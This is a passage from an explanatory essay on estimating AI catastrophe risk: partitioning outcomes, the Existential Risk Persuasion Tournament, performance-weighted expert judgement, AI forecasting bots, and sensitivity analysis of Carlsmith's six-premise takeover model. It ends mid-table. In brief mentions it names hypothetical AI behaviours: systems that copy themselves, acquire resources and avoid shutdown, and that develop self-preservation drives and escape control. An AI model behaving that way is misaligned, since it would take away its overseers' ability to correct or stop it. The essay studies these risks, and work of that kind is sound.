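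They also left full case studies for later. The paper's examples illustrate single steps and pathways, and the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests. Future studies still had to test whether different teams would give the same system similar risk levels.

### Dividing outcomes so that they don't overlap

A modeller can avoid double counting by dividing the possible futures into outcomes that exclude each other and together cover every case (a partition). The probabilities of these outcomes add up to 100%, however their causes are related.

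In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate the routes to disaster, such as misaligned AI, human misuse and competitive deployment, from three possible endpoints. The endpoints are human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future. The authors don't estimate probabilities, and they note that the endpoints may overlap. Extinction, for example, would also end civilisation and humanity's influence.

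Putting the endpoints in order removes the overlap. Each future goes under the first description that fits:

- humans are extinct;
- humans survive, but civilisation has collapsed irreversibly;
- humans survive without such a collapse, but have permanently lost their influence;
- none of these has happened.

Suppose an expert gives extinction a 2% chance, collapse 5% and disempowerment 8%, and thinks that extinction would always involve collapse and collapse would always involve disempowerment. Adding the figures gives 15%. In the partition, extinction keeps its 2%, collapse without extinction gets 3%, and disempowerment without collapse gets 3%. The total is 8%, which leaves a 92% chance that none of the three happens.

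The MIT severity scale could be used in the same way. Each expert could divide 100 points among the five levels for the worst harm AI causes by 2030 from any risk, instead of rating 24 risks separately. The share for "catastrophic" would directly estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. Experts would still have to think about how the risks are correlated, but the modeller wouldn't have to guess this afterwards.

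Dividing the total risk by outcome doesn't show which causes to work on, and dividing it among causes brings back the overlap. If a disaster requires both a reckless race and a dangerous capability, removing either one prevents it, so each is in that sense responsible for the whole risk, and their contributions add up to 200%. A government can still use these figures to choose between two policies, as long as it doesn't add the benefits together. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that blocking one route doesn't establish how much the overall risk has fallen, because other routes may remain open and may share the same weaknesses.

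### Deaths, money and loss of control

Even a perfect partition of the risks would not settle whether different kinds of harm belong in one total. The MIT scale treats them as equivalent at each level, so its thresholds imply a price for a human life. At the top of "substantial", 99 casualties correspond to $100 million, or about $1 million each if all of them are deaths. At the top of "severe", a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 each. At the start of "catastrophic", the price is $100,000 per life. Counting catastrophes without regard to type assumes these prices, though nobody on the team argued for them.

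The top level also has no upper limit. It includes both a $100 billion loss and an existential threat to humanity, so the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is not an estimate of the risk of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this distinction because an argument for extinction must also explain why people could not survive, adapt or recover. Saeri and colleagues concede that "authoritarian lock-in" might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale had no place for harm to AI systems themselves, so the experts had to adapt the human rights column. The researchers left these results out of their main figures because the answers were hard to interpret.

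There is still a good argument for a common unit. A government with a limited budget has to choose between preventing deaths and preventing financial losses, and any choice implies a rate of exchange between them. If analysts state the rate openly, other people can challenge it. The rate is hardest to set for loss of control, which has no market price and no agreed measure. Sienicki and Sienicki face a similar problem when they describe the gap between AI's capabilities and society's means of control as one quantity minus another. They treat the subtraction as conceptual shorthand because the two have no common unit.

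The alternative is a profile, which reports several figures side by side. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a single number for a whole system hides how different risks affect society, and their report card includes a profile with six dimensions:

- erosion of the social fabric;
- economic breakdown;
- failure of critical infrastructure;
- breakdown of governance;
- environmental breakdown;
- collapse of public health.

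MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, also gives a separate probability for each risk and no grand total. Both profiles still partly rely on the exchange rates, because their severity levels put deaths, money and other harms on one scale. A profile in natural units would report expected deaths, expected financial losses and the probability of a permanent loss of control.

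This is enough for some decisions. If one policy does at least as well as another on every measure and better on one, it is the better choice whatever weights people prefer. When the measures conflict, an analyst can calculate the weight at which the decision would change. Suppose one policy would prevent 10,000 expected deaths, and another, at the same cost, would cut the chance of permanent disempowerment by 0.1 percentage points. The second is better if disempowerment is worse than 10 million deaths. People who disagree widely about how bad disempowerment would be can still agree on the policy if their estimates are all above 10 million deaths or all below it.

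## Testing experts' numbers against outcomes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of the numbers in these models are judgements, and nobody can check the MIT panel's estimates until 2030. The usual way to test forecasters is to collect many of their forecasts and later compare the probabilities with what happened.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events. Four of the first five happen, but only one of the last five does.

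| Forecaster | Forecast for each of the first five | Forecast for each of the last five | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| C | 99% | 1% | 0.196 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts (p) and the outcomes (o), where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = ((p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n

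A perfect score is 0. Eight of A's forecasts were off by 0.2 and two by 0.8, which gives (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. B is also well calibrated, because half of the ten events happened. But B's forecasts don't separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. C separates them as well as A does but is overconfident, and two bad misses account for almost all of C's score.

The Brier score is a poor test of very small probabilities. If the true probability of an event is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is:

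p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second part depends on the forecast. Answering 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds just 0.000081 to the expected score, but the same error in a model of expected losses makes the loss ten times too high.

### Links with nothing to score

Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance of permanent disempowerment if misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage, while the median superforecaster estimated 5%. By Carlsmith's own numbers, such damage has only a 13.5% chance of occurring by 2070. If it never occurs, nobody can score either estimate.

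If the damage occurs and people keep control, that outcome was 1.6 times as likely under the 5% estimate as under Carlsmith's 40% estimate, which is weak evidence. If they lose control, that outcome was eight times as likely under Carlsmith's estimate, but the evidence would come too late to be useful. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, so a track record has to come from other questions. It helps only if people who are accurate on those questions are also accurate about the links.

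### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test this. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts for more debate, and participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

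The institute could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for the distant questions it tried bonuses for people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The table shows the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
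|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests each estimate partly reflects a general view of how fragile the world is. Despite the eightfold gap on extinction from AI, both groups thought AI should get priority for extra resources.

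The 3% figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, because the experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

The wording of the questions may also affect the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. An institute employee guessed that the tournament's participants were less easily swayed, since most of the experts had already formed considered views.

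Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, instead of weighing it as Bayes' theorem requires. People may look for confirmation when their forecasts won't be tested soon. In support, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. Some participants blamed the format, which was written comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates. One remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply.

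Participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This would support the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting opinions are also better at predicting events. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other's forecasts, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

### The questions that have resolved

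By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four results that AI achieved. Three are scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

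| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four outcomes are far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all four. Counted as a single surprise, the outcomes favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, the ratios between the two columns would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

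Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and here the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

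Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend formula.

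The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change formula would also score well on AI catastrophe until one occurred, because it would always predict that none will.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This test is limited because few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and events that everyone thought unlikely barely help distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability of that at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

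### Weighting experts by performance

Equal weighting doesn't account for experts' track records. SaferAI's nine cybercrime experts, for example, all counted equally under the IDEA protocol. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), instead weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't.

For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. The analyst calculates how probable it is that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. That probability is the expert's calibration score. An information score rewards narrow ranges, and the two combine as:

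weight ∝ calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The true values fall in the first expert's four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. The second expert is overconfident, with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, and scores about 0.002. Even if the second expert's ranges were twice as informative, the first would get about 200 times the weight.

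Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weights on 33 studies by setting the weights with most of the seed questions and checking them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. They did so by giving narrower ranges, since equal weights were still better calibrated. An earlier reanalysis by Robert Clemen (2008) found no clear advantage for performance weights on questions left out of the weighting. Both tests used questions from the same sets as the seeds, so they don't show how well the weights carry over to a different kind of question, as they would have to for AI catastrophe.

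The tournament's results also suggest that performance weights might not change the total much. If w is an expert's weight and x is that expert's estimate:

weighted mean of x = ordinary mean of x + cov(w, x) / mean of w

When accuracy is uncorrelated with estimates of risk, the covariance is close to zero and so is the change.

The choice of seed questions could still matter, because questions about AI benchmarks would favour the experts and questions about hydrogen and carbon capture would favour the superforecasters. If the benchmark questions gave the experts three times the superforecasters' weight, the pooled risk of extinction from AI would be 2.3%, compared with 1.0% if the weights were reversed. Benchmark questions seem more relevant to AI risk than questions about hydrogen prices, but they mainly test beliefs about how fast AI will improve. A forecaster can be right about that and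 still be wrong about whether people could contain a dangerous system.

### Near-term indicators

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change people's long-run estimates. If R is the long-run catastrophe and I is the indicator, a consistent forecaster's estimates must satisfy:

P(R) = P(I) × P(R given I) + P(not I) × P(R given not I)

The institute ran a follow-up project with 22 people, both to find such indicators and to bring opposite views together. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The two groups hardly converged, although Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely came to understand each other's arguments.

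The participants also forecast how their estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. On average, the best single indicator would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One candidate was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance, so the indicator was unlikely to change their estimate much. By the formula, its absence would lower their estimate to about 0.09%.

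The same project did narrow down the disagreement. Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically important work by 2100 at around 90%. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction and the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' for 2100 but only a third higher for the longer period, although the longer question also covered more kinds of harm. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, and a causal model that stops at 2070 or 2100 will make the two sides look further apart than one with no deadline.

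### Asking for the parts and the whole

An analyst can test estimates for consistency without waiting for any outcome. For example, an event can't be more likely by 2030 than by 2050, yet one tournament participant recalled seeing such answers. A stronger check is to ask for both the parts and the total. The superforecasters' overall estimate for Carlsmith's argument was 1%, but their median answers for its parts implied 0.2%.

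The tournament shows a larger gap between superforecasters' direct forecast of transformative AI and the one implied by their other forecasts. In a closing survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as AI that makes world output rise more than 15% above its previous peak within a year. The superforecasters had also forecast hardware prices, AI spending and efficiency gains, which are inputs to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model. That model estimates when the computing power needed to train transformative AI will become affordable. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the model gives about a 35% chance by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' inputs, about nine times their direct answer.

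The mismatch doesn't show which figure is wrong. The calculation keeps Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power is needed, and superforecasters may reject those. They may also think AI could have the computing power and still not transform the economy. The modeller would learn from either answer which link to discuss next.

Other answers pass the test. In the closing survey, the superforecasters who replied gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. They gave a 13% chance of it arriving by then, so that scenario contributes 0.13 percentage points to the total. The remaining 0.095 points imply a risk of about 0.11% if it hasn't arrived by 2070, which is reasonable because it could still arrive before 2100. Passing this test doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since they would also pass if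 all the extinction estimates were ten times as high.

### Why AI experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people who work on or study AI how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives such as self-preservation and might escape control.

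In a causal model, one underlying belief can therefore determine an expert's numbers on several links at once. This is a reason to keep each person's answers together instead of mixing different people's answers as Bates did.

Field also found that many experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety research. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, were less likely to agree that we can always turn a badly behaved AI off (15%, compared with 41% of the rest).

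Field offers only weak evidence for the suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. People could also have read the research because they were already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

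An experiment within the survey is better evidence about cause. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak intervention, but the 50 to 100 hours in the follow-up project didn't change opinions much more.

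### AI systems as forecasters

Language models already supply coefficients, as in eight of SaferAI's nine cybercrime models, so their forecasting record matters too. That record has improved quickly. In October 2025, superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.081) than GPT-4.5 (0.101) on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By mid-2026, several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison uses human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

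Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters faced the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, and the professionals won by 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 a year earlier. In the summer, their lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The four best individual forecasters were still human.

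The bots' results also support performance weights. In the spring, Metaculus picked the ten best bots on one set of questions and tested them as a team on another. Adding weaker bots made the team worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, while the best ten lost by 0.26. Selection by track record works well here because the new questions resemble the old ones.

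A single model with a simple prompt may not match a team's score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which SaferAI used in place of experts, came second among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself in the spring, but finished outside the top 20 in the full tournament. The leading bots did more elaborate research and combined several forecasts.

Typical spring questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Doing well on them shows that a forecaster can find relevant news, start from a sensible base rate and avoid overconfidence. Those skills should help with estimating a link in a causal model such as the number of ransomware attempts per group next year, for which past figures exist and new ones will arrive.

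They are much weaker evidence about a link such as disempowerment given a trillion-dollar AI failure. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for a question that resolves in three months, but it could push the estimate too low for a link that is conditional on the world having already changed drastically. The tournament's forecasts of AI progress show that skilled people can make the same mistake.

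The scores also can't show whether a forecaster is accurate about rare events. The score gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025 was about 250 times the penalty for answering 1% instead of 0.1%. Even if all 99 questions in a season were about independent rare events, and none of them happened, the result would favour the 0.1% forecaster over the 1% forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1.

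A closer test would use conditional questions whose conditions are often met. For instance, forecasters could estimate the chance that a firm pays a ransom once a ransomware group has broken in, and insurers' records could supply hundreds of outcomes. If forecasters did well on those questions, their estimates for the cybercrime links would deserve some trust. No comparable set of cases exists for the later steps of an AI takeover.

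## A sensitivity analysis worked through on the six-premise model

Analysts can't check probability estimates for the later steps of an AI takeover against outcomes, but they can calculate how much an error in each estimate would change the total risk. Carlsmith's model is simple enough to do this by hand. His 2021 estimates for the six premises were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to 5.1%. The calculations below start from his estimates and his reviewers', but they are illustrations, not results he published.

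He had reason to expect errors because, by his own account, his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient to him.

### Changing one premise at a time

The simplest test changes one premise by 10 percentage points and leaves the other five alone.

| Premise | Value | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
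| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Aligned systems much harder to build | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (capped at 100%) |

Premises 3 and 5 have the largest effect because they have the lowest values. A ten-point change is a quarter of 40% but an eighth of 80%. The total looks stable on this test, since it stays between 3.9% and 6.4%.

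Lowering all six premises by 10 points at once gives a total of 1.6%, and raising them all gives 12.7%. The highest total is now almost eight times the lowest, although no premise has moved further than before. Summing the effects of the six single changes doesn't give these totals. The summed falls would take the total to −0.2%, which is impossible, and the summed rises would take it only to 10.2%.

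*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against one-at-a-time analysis. Every combination of input values can be treated as a point in a box with one dimension per input. Moving one input at a time produces points in the middle of the box's faces and never in its corners. All of these points fit inside a sphere that just touches the faces. With three inputs the sphere fills about half of the box, but with ten it fills only 0.25%. With Carlsmith's six premises it fills 8%, and the twelve results in the table miss all 64 corners, including the one where all six estimates are too high and the one where all six are too low.

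Because the model is a pure product, changing one premise's probability multiplies the total by the same factor whatever the other probabilities are. An analyst can therefore multiply the original total by the six separate ratios and get exactly 1.6% or 12.7%. This shortcut fails when the model has a second route to catastrophe, because the total is then no longer a simple product.

Changing one input at a time is still common. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed 280 papers, mostly chosen because they were among the most cited in their fields. At least a fifth used this method on a model that was clearly nonlinear. The share rises to 65% if papers that left the method or the model's linearity unclear also count as flawed. One reason to use the method is that its results are easy to interpret, because only the input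 that changed can have affected the output. A worse reason is that varying all the inputs together may produce a range too wide for the people who commissioned the model to accept.

### Which premises account for the spread

Shifting every premise by ten points assumes that all six are equally uncertain, which is unlikely to be true. The reviewers' answers are a better basis for choosing the ranges. Eleven people, including Carlsmith, gave a probability for each of the six premises. The table below shows the range of answers for each premise after leaving out the two lowest and two highest.

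The total is 1.0% with all six premises at the bottom of these ranges and 41% with all six at the top. This span happens to be very close to the 1% to 40% that Carlsmith got from his own low and high values.

Logarithms make it easy to divide the spread among the premises, because they turn a product into a sum. If T is the total and p₁ to p₆ are the premises:

ln T = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₆

When the premises are independent, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, so each premise's share is:

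share of premise i = Var(ln pᵢ) / (Var(ln p₁) + … + Var(ln p₆))

The calculation needs a distribution within each range. If the logarithm of the value is uniformly distributed, so that the value is as likely to lie between 30% and 45% as between 60% and 90%, the variance of the logarithm is (ln(high / low))² / 12. For premise 5, the range is 30% to 90%, a ratio of 3, so the variance is 0.10.

| Premise | Range from reviewers | Share of spread | Share if every range is ±10 points |
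|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55–77% | 4% | 12% |
| 2 | 50–90% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 40–75% | 14% | 32% |
| 4 | 40–90% | 24% | 12% |
| 5 | 30–90% | 43% | 32% |
| 6 | 75–98% | 3% | 3% |

Premise 5, whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment, accounts for more of the spread than any other premise. Premise 1, whether powerful AI will be feasible by 2070, accounts for very little, although forecasters give its arrival date far more attention. Most of these eleven people gave similar answers to premise 1 and disagreed about what would follow.

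The shares depend heavily on the ranges. Premise 3 is tied for first place when every range is ten points either way, but it comes third with the reviewers' ranges. If the ranges run from the lowest answer to the highest, premise 3's share rises from 14% to 55%, almost entirely because of Thorstad's 0.1%.

Learning the exact value of a premise with a large share of the variance may also narrow the range of totals less than that share suggests. If the premises are independent, about nine-tenths of the simulated totals lie between 3% and 14%, because all six premises are rarely near the same end of their ranges. The top of this interval is about five times the bottom. Learning the exact value of premise 5 would remove 43% of the variance, but the top would still be about three times the bottom.

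### Sobol indices

Most models are not pure products, so analysts need a measure that works for any formula. The usual choice is a pair of Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index is the ratio that Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli used to measure the influence of variables in university rankings, namely the share of the output's variance that one input accounts for alone. The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

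total index of xᵢ = 1 − Var(E[y | every input except xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Here y is the model's output. If the other inputs fully determine y, the fraction equals 1 and the total index of xᵢ is zero. An analyst can then fix xᵢ at any value in its range without changing y.

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In Carlsmith's model, raising the probability of premise 5 by 10 percentage points adds 1.3 points to the total risk if the other premises keep his estimates. It adds 0.3 points if they are at the bottom of the reviewers' ranges and 4.6 points if they are at the top.

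With those ranges, premise 5 has a first-order index of 40% and a total index of 45%. The six first-order indices add up to 92%, and interactions account for the other 8%. These figures differ slightly from the shares in the table because they divide the variance of the total itself, not of its logarithm. A rise from 10% to 20% counts for much more than a rise from 1% to 2% on the plain scale, but the two count equally on the logarithmic scale. The plain scale suits decisions based on expected losses, and the logarithmic scale suits an analyst who wants to know why people's estimates differ by factors of ten.

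A model with six inputs has 63 indices, one for each input and each possible group of inputs. *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection* (2018) notes that analysts with many inputs usually compute only the first-order and total indices, since the rest take a lot of computation and are hard to interpret.

The output can also be a yes-or-no result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a model with six uncertain inputs, in which an intelligence explosion occurs if two ratios, one for efficiency and one for capability, are both above 1. The analysis draws the inputs at random, records whether each draw leads to an explosion, and calculates how much of the variation in that result each input explains. One growth rate is the denominator of both ratios, so a low draw raises both, which links the ratios even though the analysis draws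 the six inputs independently. An analyst could apply the same method to Carlsmith's model by recording whether each simulated total is above a threshold such as 10%.

### Morris screening for large models

Estimating Sobol indices requires many runs of the model. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) gives the number of runs as N × (k + 2), where k is the number of inputs and N the number of random samples. With 1,000 samples, Carlsmith's six-premise model would need 8,000 runs. A computer can multiply six numbers 8,000 times almost instantly, but if each run of a model took an hour, 8,000 runs would take most of a year.

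Morris screening finds the inputs that matter with less computation. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes each input once in turn, and records how much the output changes for each step, which is called an elementary effect. The analyst repeats the process from other random points. An input is important if the average size of its effects is large. If its effects also vary a lot between starting points, the input interacts with others or has a curved relationship with the output. Premise 5 would show this variation, since its effect ranges from 0.3 to 4.6 points.

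Each starting point takes k + 1 runs, so ten starting points would take 70 runs for Carlsmith's model. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) reports that, for 12 inputs, a variance-based analysis needs at least 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as a basic Morris analysis. Morris screening changes one input at a time, but Saltelli and colleagues class it as a global method because it does so from many points across the input ranges. It ranks the inputs roughly and does not divide the output variance among them.

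Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, describe screening as a coarse sorting of many inputs, which makes it a natural first stage. Models built on judgement are usually limited by the experts' time rather than computing time. A modeller could guess a wide range for every input, run a Morris screen, and interview experts in full only about the inputs that rank near the top.

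### Changing the structure

None of these methods questions the multiplication itself. A separate test is to change the model and recalculate.

Suppose there is another route to catastrophe that has a 5% chance and is independent of the six premises. The combined risk is:

1 − (1 − 0.051) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.099

Adding a second route with a 5% probability raises the total from 5.1% to 9.9%, more than a ten-point shift in any single premise can. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest what this route could be by splitting existential risk into outcomes that involve a specified catastrophe and outcomes that do not. The second group could include a gradual loss of human power. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, so his product leaves out a gradual takeover that never does that much. Treating the two routes as mutually exclusive would give 10.1%, so how they relate makes little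 difference unless they overlap heavily. The total depends strongly on the 5% figure, which is invented.

Another test is to merge premises. Replacing premises 4 and 5 with their product, 26%, doesn't change the total, but someone who estimates the merged premise directly may give a different number. Carlsmith's three-premise version (65%, 35% and 20%) gives 4.6%.

| Model | Total | All premises 10 points lower | All premises 10 points higher |
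|---|---|---|---|
| Six premises | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |
| Six premises and a separate 5% route | 9.9% | 6.5% | 17.0% |
| Three premises | 4.6% | 1.4% | 10.1% |

The separate route changes the central figure and also keeps the total from falling below 5%, whatever anyone learns about alignment or human control. Without that route, evidence against the premises could bring the risk close to zero.

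Merging premises hardly changes the total but greatly changes how the premises rank. In the three-premise version, the last premise covers everything from deployment to catastrophe and is set at just 20%. Shifting it ten points either way moves the total between 2.3% and 6.8%, and when every premise is given the same range, it accounts for 73% of the spread. An advocate could therefore make almost any part of the argument look decisive by merging it with its neighbours, or unimportant by splitting it up.

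So far each premise has varied independently within its range, but the reviewers' answers were correlated, so the last change to test is correlation. In the extreme case, all six premises are at the same relative point in their ranges, as if one general attitude determined them all.

| | Independent premises | Premises that always move together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| Middle nine-tenths of totals | 3–14% | 1–34% |

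The truth probably lies between these columns. Carlsmith noticed the same problem when he sampled from ranges for his premises. Sampling narrowed the spread of totals a little but missed some of the correlations. Correlated premises also make it impossible to divide the spread among individual premises as before, because two or more premises jointly account for part of the variance. If one attitude drives all six answers, the useful question is what would change it.

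### Whether any of this would change a decision

A total-risk estimate can be very uncertain without the uncertainty affecting a decision. Suppose a government counts the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units and can buy a safeguard that costs 20 units and halves the risk. If the risk is p, the safeguard saves 500 × p units on average, so it is worth buying when p is above 4%. At 5.1%, the government should buy it.

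The next step is to find how far each premise would have to fall, with the others unchanged, before the total reached 4%:

- premise 1 or 4 would have to fall from 65% to 51%;
- premise 2 would have to fall from 80% to 62%;
- premise 3 or 5 would have to fall from 40% to 31%;
- premise 6 would have to fall from 95% to 74%.

Only premises 2, 4 and 5 could fall that far within the reviewers' ranges. Premise 3 accounts for slightly more of the spread than premise 2, but no value in its range would reverse this decision, because Carlsmith's value is the lowest in that range. If the safeguard cost 2 units instead of 20, it would be worth buying at any risk above 0.4%. The lowest total from the reviewers' ranges is 1.0%, so more work on the premises would not help with this choice.

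Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar exercise in their paper on cyber thresholds. An analyst can vary the starting probabilities in a Bayesian network to see which ones push the result past a limit, then set intermediate limits on those probabilities. A regulator might not be able to measure total risk directly but could watch for a particular AI capability that would raise one of them. This only works if somebody has already set a limit on the result. Murray and colleagues cite one from aviation, the US rule that failures which prevent continued safe flight must happen less than once per billion flight hours.

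### The value of learning one input

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) combines uncertainty with its effect on decisions. Giles and Goda (2017), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, define it as the average benefit of knowing some of a model's uncertain inputs. When the aim is to minimise losses, the formula is:

EVPPI = expected loss from the best choice now − average expected loss if one could learn x and then choose

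Suppose the probability of premise 5 is equally likely to be 10% or 70%. Its average is 40%, so the total risk is still 5.1%. The table shows the expected losses from the same 20-unit safeguard.

| | Premise 5 is 10% | Premise 5 is 70% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
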